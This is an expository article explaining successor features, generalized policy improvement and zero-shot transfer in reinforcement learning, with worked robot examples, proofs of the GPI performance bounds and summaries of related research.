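# Successor features, generalized policy improvement and zero-shot transfer in reinforcement learning

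## Rewards, values and predictions about the future

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from experience and from a numerical signal, called the reward, that scores what happens to it. A typical agent learns one way of behaving for one reward. If its designers later want it to do something else, they write a new reward and train it again, often from scratch.

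Successor features, generalized policy improvement and forward-backward representations are meant to avoid a second round of training when the reward changes. The agent first learns to predict where its behavior leads, and these predictions do not depend on the reward. When a reward is specified, the agent combines it with the stored predictions and acts on the result immediately. The approach relies on one line of algebra from the early 1990s, which uses mostly older, standard terms.

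### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another (the dynamics), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, if a robot's motor weakens as it heats up, the state has to include the motor's temperature.

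As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of three rooms, with a kitchen at the left end, a hall in the middle and a workshop at the right end. It has two actions, left and right, and a step against an end wall leaves it where it is. The reward is 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen and 0 for every other step.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always left" is a policy. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. With γ = 0.5, a robot that starts in the hall and always goes left enters the kitchen on its first step and never leaves, so its return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. From the workshop it needs one extra step that earns nothing, and the return is 0.5 × 2 = 1. (A discount factor of one half keeps the arithmetic short. Practitioners generally set γ close to 1; at 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds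 up to 100.)

The action-value function, written Q, is the expected return from taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

π is the policy, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent enters after taking action a in state s, r(s₁) is the reward for entering s₁, and E is the average over chance. Under "always left", Q(hall, left) is 2. Q(hall, right) is 0.5, because the robot steps into the workshop, returns to the hall and reaches the kitchen on its third step.

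### How an agent learns values and improves on them

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state on, and this gives the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r(s₁) + γ Q^π(s₁, a₁) ]

where a₁ is the action that the policy takes in s₁. For the robot that goes right from the hall, the equation reads 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which agrees with the long sum.

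Temporal-difference learning turns the equation into a learning rule. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way toward a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state and action. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the robot goes left from the hall, and it closes half of the gap each time. The target is 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so Q(hall, left) rises to 0.5. Two more steps left in the kitchen raise Q(kitchen, left) to 0.5 and then to 0.875. With more experience, the estimates settle at the true values, provided the corrections shrink over time where chance is involved. The agent does not need to know the dynamics. In Q-learning, a widely used variant, the target uses the action with the highest estimate in the next state instead of the action the policy takes, so the agent can learn the values of good behavior from a record of mediocre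 behavior.

Values can be used to improve a policy. A policy is greedy with respect to Q if in each state it takes the action with the highest Q. Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that the greedy policy does at least as well, from every state, as the policy whose values it uses. Suppose the robot starts with "always right", which earns nothing in the long run. Under this policy, a step left is worth 1 and a step right is worth 0 in both the hall and the kitchen, so the greedy policy goes left in both. In the workshop both actions are worth 0, and the robot keeps going right. When this new policy is evaluated, the hall is worth 2, so a step left from the workshop is worth 1. The next greedy policy is therefore "always left", which is optimal for this reward.

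### What a new reward costs

Suppose the robot's owner now prefers the workshop, so the reward is 3 for every step that ends there, 1 for the kitchen as before, and 0 for the hall. The stored Q-function is little help because it combines what happens and how much it is worth into a single total. The entry "hall, left: 2" came from an endless run of kitchen visits, but a single reward of 2 on the next step would have produced the same number. The total alone is not enough to work out what the same behavior would yield under different rewards, so the robot has to learn its values again. Methods that learn values or policies directly from experience in this way are called model-free.

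A model-based agent instead learns the dynamics, for example that going left from the hall leads to the kitchen and going right leads to the workshop. This world model contains no rewards, so it remains valid when the prices change. It also contains no policy, so the agent must plan, which means computing a policy from the model. One way is to start with a value of 0 for each room and sweep through the rooms repeatedly, replacing each value with the highest available sum of next reward and discounted next value. With the new prices, the first sweep favors staying in the kitchen, at 1 against 0 for leaving. After the second sweep, both options are worth 1.5. After the third, leaving for the workshop is better, at 2.25 against 1.75. Three sweeps over three rooms take very little computation, but planning for a simulated body with dozens of joints takes a lot. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning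 Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) identifies this repeated planning as the weakness of world models when tasks keep changing.

Another approach is to give the value function a description of the reward as an extra input and train it on many rewards at once. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues call this a direct representation in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its best-known form is goal-conditioned learning, where each task is to reach a particular state and the description is that state. The drawback is that the network must learn the entire relation between rewards and values from examples, even though part of that relation is known exactly.

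### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed to describe each state by the states that follow it. For a fixed policy, his successor representation is a table of expected future visits, in which a visit one step later counts γ times as much. In the version with actions, the entry M^π(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent enters s′ after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. For the robot and the policy "always left", the table is:

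| Room and first action | Visits to kitchen | Visits to hall | Visits to workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, left | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| kitchen, right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hall, left | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| hall, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| workshop, left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| workshop, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row sums to 2, the discounted number of steps in an endless run. No reward went into the table. To bring one in, group the terms of the return by the state in which they arise:

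Q^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t E[ r(s_{t+1}) ] = Σ_{s′} M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′)

Value is the table times the reward vector, which lists the reward for each state. With the new rewards (1, 0, 3), going right from the hall is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.5, while going left is worth 2. The robot can compute these values with a few multiplications, without planning or taking any more steps in the corridor.

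An agent can learn the table with standard temporal-difference learning, one column at a time. Each column is the action-value function for a reward of 1 in that column's room and 0 elsewhere, so the table satisfies its own Bellman equation. The kitchen column, for example, repeats the Q-values for the original reward. The agent has to learn one value function per state, whereas an ordinary agent learns only one in total.

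Dayan mainly wanted to generalize well when estimating returns, rather than to transfer to new rewards. He argued that an agent should treat two states as similar to the extent that their successors are similar, and illustrated the idea on a navigation task. In the corridor, for example, the rows "kitchen, left" and "hall, left" are identical, so the two situations have the same value under every possible reward, and whatever the agent learns about one holds for the other.

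Touati and colleagues place methods derived from this table between model-free and model-based learning. Like a world model, the table represents the dynamics separately from the reward. Unlike a world model, it already contains long-term predictions, so no simulation is needed. However, those predictions hold for only one policy.

If the dynamics change, the table can become wrong even for steps that still work as before. Suppose the door between the hall and the workshop jams. The robot can still move right in the workshop, but the row "workshop, right" is now wrong because its predictions include the robot later walking out through the door. A world model would need corrections only for the steps that the door blocks.

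The other, more important consequence is that the table may not lead to the best policy for a new reward. Multiplying it by the new reward vector gives the exact value of the old policy, but acting greedily on those values only guarantees an improvement on that policy. Under the new reward, the table gives 2 for staying in the kitchen and 1 for stepping right, so the robot stays. Leaving would earn 3 if it then kept going right, but the table for "always left" has no entry for that. Storing a table for every policy would solve this. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that if the stored set contains an optimal policy for each reward of interest, the optimal value is the largest of the products between table and reward vector. The corridor has only eight policies that pick one definite action per room, but a grid of 100 cells with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, which is far too many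 to store.

### Transfer and zero-shot transfer

Transfer usually means any benefit that training on one task brings to another. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses a narrower sense, also used here, in which the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor stay fixed and only the reward differs between tasks. In the paper's two examples, an animal in the same landscape values water more when it is thirsty and food more when it is hungry, and a manufacturer runs a stable production line while the prices of its goods change. A robot that has to adapt to a new building or a heavier arm falls outside this definition.

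Barreto and colleagues define transfer by comparing how well an agent performs on a new task after different amounts of training. Transfer occurs if an agent trained on a larger set of tasks always performs at least as well on the new task as it would have after training on only part of that set, or on nothing. They measure performance once the new reward is known but before the agent has improved its policy on the new task. The definition is strict in requiring that extra training never reduce performance, but an agent can meet it and still perform poorly.

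Zero-shot transfer is more demanding, and Touati and colleagues describe it in two phases. The agent first sees transitions (state, action, next state) without rewards and builds a compact representation of the environment from them. Later someone specifies a reward, and the agent must immediately produce a good policy by elementary computations, with no further learning or planning. Ideally, this policy performs nearly as well as one an ordinary agent would learn from the same data with that reward included. They note that the problem has a trivial solution in principle, which is to list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn an optimal policy for each in advance. A practical method has to exploit what the tasks have in common. In their example, learning to get from a to c is not independent of learning to get from a to b and from b to c.

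Di Ventura and colleagues do not count fine-tuning or planning as elementary computation, because both produce policies that the trained representation did not already contain. For other methods, they propose "instant extraction" as a reference point, meaning that the computation needed to obtain the policy must not grow with the number of behaviors the representation holds. A network that takes a description of the reward as input and returns an action meets this criterion, but a search through a library of stored policies does not. Such a search only selects among behaviors the agent already has, however, and researchers commonly accept such methods as zero-shot. Di Ventura and colleagues do not draw a sharp boundary for these methods, which seems right, since searching ten policies is very different in practice from searching ten million.

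The definition also depends on how the agent receives the reward. The agent may get an explicit function that it can evaluate at any state, such as 1 at one location and 0 everywhere else. Or it may get a limited number of states labelled with their rewards, from which it must infer the rest. Touati and colleagues reserve "truly zero-shot" for the explicit function and call the case with samples few-shot and zero-planning. The literature often blurs this distinction, but samples can leave rewards unknown. If the robot's owner labels a visit to the kitchen and a visit to the hall but forgets the workshop, one entry of the reward vector is missing, and the robot can't work it out from what it knows about the corridor. In a world with continuous positions and speeds, almost every entry is missing, however many samples the owner provides, and the table of visits is infinite too. Successor features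 deal with both problems by describing each state with a short list of numbers and predicting the future sums of those numbers, where Dayan's table counts visits.

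## Successor features

A robot in a real building passes through thousands of positions, but its owner may care only about how much food and how many tools it delivers. Successor features predict totals of this kind. Barreto and colleagues assume that every step from a state s through an action a to a next state s′ has a short vector of numbers, its features φ(s, a, s′), and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

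r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

The product is the sum of each feature multiplied by its reward weight. The weights w change only when the task changes. For example, if the features are the kilograms of food and of tools delivered on a step, w lists the price per kilogram of each.

Write r₁, r₂, … for the rewards of the first step, the second step and so on, and φ₁, φ₂, … for their features. Then:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

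= E[ φ₁·w + γ φ₂·w + γ² φ₃·w + … ]

= E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ]·w

= ψ^π(s, a)·w

The first line defines Q, and the second writes each reward as a weighted sum of features. Because w is constant, the third line takes it outside the sum and the expectation. The remaining factor is ψ, the successor features, which is the expected discounted sum of future features after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. ψ has as many entries as φ, and the reward weights do not appear in it.

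With one feature per state, equal to 1 when the agent enters that state and 0 otherwise, ψ is a row of Dayan's table of visits. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) therefore calls successor features a strict generalization of that table. With other features, ψ can be much shorter than a row of the table. In the three-room corridor, if the owner only ever rewards entering the kitchen and the workshop, two features are enough because the hall doesn't need one.

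### A worked example

A delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9 can serve as an example. The first feature is kilograms of food delivered and the second is kilograms of tools delivered. From the start state s, action A delivers 1 kg of food and action B delivers 1 kg of tools, and both end the run. Action M delivers nothing and leads to a depot, state m. From m, action x delivers 0.9 kg of food, y delivers 0.9 kg of tools, and u delivers 0.8 kg of each. All three end the run.

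Policy 1 is optimal when only food is rewarded, w = (1, 0). It chooses A in s, because A yields 1 immediately, while the detour through the depot yields at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In m it chooses x. Policy 2 is optimal when only tools are rewarded, w = (0, 1). It chooses B in s and y in m.

| State and action | Features φ | ψ under policy 1 | ψ under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
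| s, B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| s, M | (0, 0) | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| m, x | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| m, y | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| m, u | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |

When an action ends the run, ψ equals φ. The policy affects only the row for M, because M is the only action that leaves the robot with another choice. Under policy 1, the robot then chooses x, so ψ(s, M) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (0.9, 0) = (0.81, 0).

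Suppose the reward is 1 for food and 0.5 for tools. From s, policy 1 has value (1, 0)·(1, 0.5) = 1 and policy 2 has value (0, 1)·(1, 0.5) = 0.5. Going to the depot first would have value 0.81 under policy 1 and 0.405 under policy 2.

### Learning ψ and w

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s₁) + γ ψ^π(s₁, a₁) ]

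Any method that learns values can therefore learn ψ, treating each feature as a reward of its own. The usual temporal-difference loss for a recorded step from s to s′ is

L(ψ) = ‖ φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ̄(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and ψ̄ is a recent estimate that the update treats as a constant. If s′ ends the run, the target is φ alone. The action a′ is the one π would take in s′, whatever the robot actually did next, so a single record of experience can train the successor features of several policies.

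Suppose the robot has already learned ψ(m, x) = (0.9, 0), but its estimate for ψ(s, M) is still (0, 0). Under policy 1, the target for ψ(s, M) is (0.81, 0). If each update moves the estimate halfway to the target, the estimate becomes (0.405, 0) and then (0.6075, 0).

With few states and known dynamics, the agent can solve for ψ exactly instead of learning it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the matrix form Ψ = (I − γT)⁻¹Φ, where T holds the transition probabilities between states under the policy and Φ holds the expected features of the next step from each state. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses features for which ψ has a simple formula, such as the eigenvectors of the transition matrix. If the expected value of a feature on the next step is always λ times its present value, its discounted sum is a geometric series, and ψ for that feature is φ/(1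 − γλ). The agent then only has to learn w.

Finding w is a simpler problem than finding ψ because it involves no prediction of the future. The agent looks for the weights that best reproduce the rewards it has observed:

w = argmin Σ ( r − φ·w )²

Finding w is ordinary linear regression. If the robot earns 1 for A and 0.5 for B, it has two equations in two unknown weights and finds w = (1, 0.5). In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) point out that once an agent has good successor features, a new reinforcement learning problem essentially reduces to this regression.

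Regression can also be unstable. In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) first solved for w exactly on each small batch of experience. Where rewards were rare, the solution depended too much on which steps were in the batch, so they adjusted w gradually instead.

### Which rewards fit the linear form

Any single reward can be written as a weighted sum of features, because the designer can make the reward itself a feature and give it a weight of 1. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) makes the same point about learned features, since a network can learn to copy the reward into one of them. This does not help with transfer, however, because the successor feature of the reward is just the Q-function for that reward.

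Once φ is fixed, successor features can represent only some reward functions exactly. The delivery robot has six possible steps, so a reward function is a list of six numbers, and two weights can produce only a small part of all such lists. The reward for M is always 0, for example, and the reward for x is always 0.9 times the reward for A. Suppose the owner wants a reward of 1 for delivering food alone or tools alone (A or B) and 0 for a mixed load (u). A and B require w = (1, 1), but these weights give u a reward of 1.6. Regression on the three steps gives weights of about (0.44, 0.44), which predict 0.44 for A and B and 0.70 for u, so the load the owner does not want gets the highest fitted reward of the three. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) calls this dependence on φ the central limitation of successor features.

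### Collapse when the features are learned too

An agent that sees camera images usually isn't given features, so its network has to learn φ as well as ψ. If the two are trained together on the Bellman loss, the network can reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict, because φ is part of the target. For example, the loss is zero if φ and ψ are zero everywhere.

Chua and colleagues prove that other constants also give zero error, as long as φ = (1 − γ)ψ. In a continuing task with γ = 0.9, the network could output φ = (1, 1) and ψ = (10, 10) for every state and action, and the error in each component would be 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Many implementations scale φ to length 1, which rules out zero but still allows any constant vector of that length. After this collapse, all actions have the same value under every w, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Ordinary value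 learning avoids the problem because the environment supplies the reward and the network cannot change it.

Chua and colleagues also observed the collapse in training. In a two-room grid world, the successor features of different inputs came to point in almost the same direction, and the agent performed poorly. To prevent collapse, some researchers had earlier required that a second network be able to reconstruct the image from φ, and others had pushed the features of different states toward being orthogonal (at right angles). Chua and colleagues agree that these measures prevent collapse but find that they can impair learning of the task or add computation.

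Their own remedy drops the Bellman loss for ψ and trains on rewards and values:

L_w = ½ ( r − φ·w )²

L_ψ = ½ ( r + γ max ψ̄(s′, a′)·w − ψ(s, a)·w )²

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The first loss updates only w. The second is the ordinary Q-learning loss with Q written as ψ·w, and it trains ψ together with the image-processing layers that produce φ. Constant outputs no longer give zero loss, because rewards differ between states. If the first loss also updated φ, a network could predict rewards well where most are zero by shrinking φ toward zero, and agents trained this way learned worse.

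The experiments trained the method on images from grid worlds, three-dimensional rooms and simulations of running bodies, usually switching between two tasks. It matched or beat a standard Q-learning agent and the earlier successor-feature methods. When parts of the floor were slippery, so that at least 30% of the chosen actions there were replaced by random ones, the other successor-feature methods failed to learn the second task effectively.

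Chua and colleagues claim that their losses yield true successor features, but their proof shows that the second loss corrects ψ only along the direction of w. Suppose the delivery robot trains with w = (1, 1) and learns to choose M and then u. The true successor features of M are then (0.72, 0.72), worth 1.44. The vector (1.44, 0) is also worth 1.44, so the second loss is the same for both. If the owner later pays only for food, the wrong vector gives this behavior a value of 1.44, twice the true value of 0.72. Training on several values of w reduces this ambiguity. They also found that a small network could recover the true table of visits from the learned features with low error in a grid world, so in that case at least the features held more than one task's values.

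The method also needs task rewards during training, so it cannot be used to pretrain an agent without them. For reward-free pretraining, *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) combines a loss for predicting future features with a penalty that keeps features orthogonal. This combination had the highest average returns of the losses the paper compared. *TD-JEPA* (2025) proves that, under idealized training, features that start out varied stay varied. The proof assumes that the network solves its prediction problem exactly before each feature update, which real training only approximates.

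### How ψ differs from related predictions

Unlike a world model, ψ does not preserve the order of events. ψ(s, M) = (0.81, 0) could mean that 0.81 kg of food arrives at once or that 0.9 kg arrives one step later. A world model of the example lists all six steps, so an agent can use it to work out what happens if M is followed by u, a combination that neither policy contains.

A general value function is the expected discounted sum of any signal, such as a battery reading or the number of collisions. Each entry of ψ is a general value function whose signal is one of the features. Barreto and colleagues note that successor features add a criterion for choosing the signals: their weighted sums should reproduce the rewards of interest.

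A goal-conditioned value function gives the value of the best behavior for whatever goal it receives, whereas ψ always describes the same policy. If the owner stops rewarding food and starts rewarding tools, a well-trained goal-conditioned function gives a value of 1 at the start, for choosing B. Policy 1's successor features give a value of 0, because that policy still chooses A.

### When the dynamics change

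Like Dayan's table, ψ can become wrong when the dynamics change. If the food counter closes, A now ends the run without a delivery, but the stored ψ(s, A) is still (1, 0). With w = (1, 0), the robot values A at 1 and chooses it again, although M followed by x would earn 0.81. A better regression estimate of w cannot help, because the reward for food has not changed. The robot has to try A and correct ψ. One update that halves the error is enough here, because it lowers the value of A to 0.5, which is below 0.81.

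Barreto and colleagues argue that separating ψ from w is useful because an agent needs to relearn only the part that has changed. The separation is less clean when the network also learns φ. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) use the two losses from the 2024 paper while the dynamics drift, and both φ and ψ have to adapt. In one test the probability that an action fails keeps changing, and in another a simulated body becomes heavier and lighter. The paper's method keeps several copies of ψ that change at different speeds, and the slow copies pull the fast ones back toward older predictions. This worked better than protecting Q-values in the same way, and methods that protect old knowledge beat methods that reset parts of the network to keep it adaptable. Keeping old predictions probably helps here because the drift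 can return to earlier conditions.

Another approach is to describe the dynamics with weights too. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) represents the probability of each transition as a weighted sum of known functions, so a new friction or wind strength becomes a new set of weights. On grid tasks with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, the agent reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a successor-feature agent without this addition. However, the dynamics must fit the weighted sum, just as rewards must fit φ·w. Predictions learned under one set of dynamics are exact only for the first step when applied to another, and the guarantee weakens as the two sets differ more.

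### One policy at a time

ψ also shares the table's limitation to one policy, even when the features, weights and dynamics are correct. Suppose food and tools both pay 1. Policies 1 and 2 are each worth 1 from the start. The best plan is to go to the depot and take the mixed load, which is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. Both tables value M at only 0.81, because policy 1 would continue with x and policy 2 with y. A robot that acts greedily on either table stays with A or B and never reaches the depot, where the same table would correctly favor u. To discover the value of M, it would have to switch to u in the depot and then recompute ψ for the changed policy.

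Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection with a similar small example and test how much it matters. Their agent learned one ψ in a grid of 100 cells and kept updating it as the goal moved. When the goal moved by a single cell, keeping the old ψ clearly helped. When the goal moved between the four corners, the agent still averaged 34.5 steps per run, against 99.5 for a comparable Q-learning agent, but it returned to random exploration after each move and then gradually explored less. When its exploration rate instead stayed at 30% throughout, it learned the first corner goal and then ran out of time on the others until a similar goal came back.

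Lehnert and colleagues conclude that an old ψ can only be a starting point for learning the new policy. This is fair for an agent with a single ψ, but Barreto and colleagues store a ψ for each of several policies and let the agent choose among them in every state.

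## Generalized policy improvement

An agent with several stored policies could evaluate each of them under the new reward, pick the best one at the start and follow it to the end. Barreto and colleagues let the agent reconsider in every state instead. It computes the value of every available action under every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value found anywhere:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a)

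Here i runs over the stored policies. The rule is called generalized policy improvement, or GPI. (The same abbreviation also stands for generalized policy iteration, which in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) means the back-and-forth between evaluating a policy and improving it.)

With successor features, each value takes little computation because it is a dot product, ψ^{π_i}(s, a)·w. Ten policies and four actions require forty dot products per state. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) calls this step generalized policy evaluation. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the GPI rule does not require successor features, since the values could come from any source. Without successor features, however, the agent would have to relearn the value of every old policy for each new reward, and it could use the same effort to learn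 a good policy for the new task directly.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the agent's estimate of each Q^{π_i} is off by at most ε in any state and for any action. Barreto and colleagues' first theorem then guarantees, for every state and action, that the GPI policy π satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With exact values, ε is 0 and the GPI policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state.

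The proof for exact values takes a few lines. Write Q_max(s, a) for the highest of the stored values, max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a). Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives r₁, arrives in s₁ and from there collects Q_max(s₁, π(s₁)). GPI chooses the action with the highest Q_max, so this amount is at least Q_max(s₁, π_i(s₁)) for any stored policy π_i, and therefore at least Q^{π_i}(s₁, π_i(s₁)). It follows that

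E[ r₁ + γ Q_max(s₁, π(s₁)) ] ≥ E[ r₁ + γ Q^{π_i}(s₁, π_i(s₁)) ] = Q^{π_i}(s, a)

where the equality is the Bellman equation for π_i. Since this holds for every i, the left side is at least Q_max(s, a). The same inequality applies again in s₁, so replacing Q_max(s₁, π(s₁)) with E[ r₂ + γ Q_max(s₂, π(s₂)) ] cannot lower the total. After k replacements,

E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^{k−1} r_k + γ^k Q_max(s_k, π(s_k)) ] ≥ Q_max(s, a)

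As k grows, the last term on the left goes to zero, leaving the GPI policy's return, Q^π(s, a). This return is therefore at least Q_max(s, a).

If the value estimates are off by at most ε, each replacement can lower the value by up to (1 + γ)ε. With discounting, these losses add up to at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). The estimated maximum can also differ from the true one by up to ε, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 therefore lowers the value by at most 0.2 when γ is 0.9, and by at most 2 when γ is 0.99.

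The penalty is the same as for ordinary greedy improvement on one policy, no matter how many policies the agent stores. But ε is the largest error in any of the tables, and a single overestimate can determine which action the agent takes. Barreto and colleagues' agent therefore keeps correcting whichever ψ gave the highest value.

*Reinforcement Learning* states the guarantee for new reward weights that are weighted sums of the training tasks' weights, but the proof doesn't require this condition. The stored policies can be optimal for some task, mediocre or random, as long as the agent knows their values under the new reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends the theorem to games in which two players take turns, and also allows for approximate values.

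### Why the maximum is usually no policy's value function

Ordinary policy improvement starts from the value function of an actual policy. GPI starts from Q_max, which usually isn't one. Suppose a robot can go to room p, go to room q, or take a lift that stops at either room with equal probability. The work in each room takes several steps and is worth 1 on arrival if the robot does it properly. Policy 1 does the work in p and earns nothing in q, while policy 2 does the opposite. With a discount factor of 0.9 the values are:

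| Choice | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Q_max | GPI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to p | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| go to q | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| take the lift | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

If a policy has a value of 0.9 in both rooms, it must earn a reward of 1 in each, so its value in the lift is also 0.9. No policy can therefore have a value of 0.9 in both rooms and 0.45 in the lift. The GPI policy acts like policy 1 in p and like policy 2 in q, so it earns 1 wherever the lift stops. A robot that committed to one stored policy before entering the lift would earn half as much on average.

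GPI improves on all the stored policies when different ones are best in different states. If one of them is best in every state, GPI reduces to an ordinary greedy step on that policy. Barreto and colleagues conclude from this that, as long as the reward stays the same, the agent can evaluate the GPI policy once and discard the old ones, because the new policy is at least as good in every state. Keeping the old policies is useful when the reward changes, since any of them may then be the best in some states.

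Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, add that if the GPI policy's values equal Q_max everywhere, the policy is optimal. So unless the GPI policy is optimal, GPI raises the value of some action in some state above Q_max, though the agent may never take that action.

### GPI on the delivery robot

The delivery robot has a policy for food and a policy for tools, and now both pay 1 per kilogram, so w = (1, 1). Multiplying the stored successor features by these weights gives the first two columns of values:

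| State and action | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | GPI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s, M | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| m, x | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| m, y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| m, u | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If the robot starts in the depot, m, policy 1 delivers food and policy 2 delivers tools, and each earns 0.9. GPI picks the mixed load, u, which neither stored policy ever chooses, and earns 1.6.

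From the start state, s, GPI has the same problem as a robot with a single table. It takes A or B and earns 1, and misses the 1.44 from fetching the mixed load, because the stored value of M still assumes that one of the old policies takes over in the depot. (With equal prices the two tables happen to agree, so GPI does no more here than a greedy step on either of them.)

To fix this, the robot has to evaluate its new policy. In m that policy takes u, so the successor features of M become 0.9 × (0.8, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.72), which are worth 1.44 under the new weights. A second round of improvement picks M and reaches the optimum. Here the second round needs one update of one table entry. When a good choice lies many steps ahead, its value may need many rounds to propagate back to the start, and all of those rounds are further learning on the new task.

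GPI also misses the best plan at many unequal prices. If food pays 1 and tools pay b, the mixed load is worth 0.72 × (1 + b) from the start, which exceeds 1 when b is above about 0.39. GPI misses the best plan for all values of b from there to about 2.6.

A world model can close the gap without further learning. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions a 2023 extension that adds a search with a possibly approximate model when the agent chooses an action. In the example, looking one step ahead is enough, because the robot can simulate M, find that u is worth 1.6 in the depot, and discount that to 1.44.

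Thakoor and colleagues enlarge the set of policies that GPI compares. Their agent also evaluates behavior that follows one stored policy and switches to another with a fixed probability at each step. To do this, it chains together models that sample future states under each policy, and it needs no learning beyond those models. They place the method between greedy improvement and full planning. It can help when a good plan needs one policy first and another later, such as one that reaches a door and then one that works only in the room behind it. It would not help the delivery robot, because neither of its policies chooses u, and switching between them leaves M at 0.81.

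*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea into a planner that searches over sequences of pretrained policies. On long navigation and manipulation tasks, it achieved an average relative improvement of 200% over planning single actions with a one-step world model. This figure doesn't measure the gain over plain GPI.

GPI's choices can depend on whether the library holds every policy tried in training or only the best ones. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* uses this difference to tell apart two accounts of how people handle a new task. In its experimental design, GPI over all the policies a person tried in training predicts the same choices as planning with a model, while GPI over only the policies that were optimal in training predicts different ones. The delivery robot's library also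 holds only the policies that were best in training. A third policy that took u in the depot would have put M at 1.44 in its table, even if that policy was never the best for food alone or tools alone.

### How far from optimal?

The guarantee so far compares GPI only with the stored policies, which may all be bad at the new task. Barreto and colleagues' second theorem compares it with the best possible policy. It assumes that each stored policy π_j is optimal for some task with weights w_j. For a new task with weights w,

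Q\*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

Q\* is the optimal value function for the new task, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from the new task's weights to those of the nearest solved task.

The argument compares the new task with that nearest task. If two reward functions differ by at most δ on any step, a policy's returns under them differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). The best achievable returns on the two tasks differ by at most the same amount. An optimal policy for the old task therefore falls short of the optimal return on the new one by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ is at most φ_max × ‖w − w_j‖. GPI does at least as well as the old policy, so the same bound applies to it.

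For the delivery robot, the longest feature vector is (0.8, 0.8), with length 1.13. The solved tasks nearest to (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both at distance 1. With γ = 0.9 and exact values, the bound is 20 × 1.13 × 1, or about 22.6. The theorem is stated for action-values, but with exact values the same argument bounds the loss in return from a state. From s, that loss is 1.44 − 1 = 0.44.

A bound of 22.6 is uninformative here because the robot always earns between 0 and 1.6. Most of the slack comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ), which allows for the two rewards differing by the maximum on every step forever, whereas the robot makes only one delivery. The bound also does not reflect any gain from combining policies, since with exact values an agent that ran only the nearest task's policy would satisfy it too.

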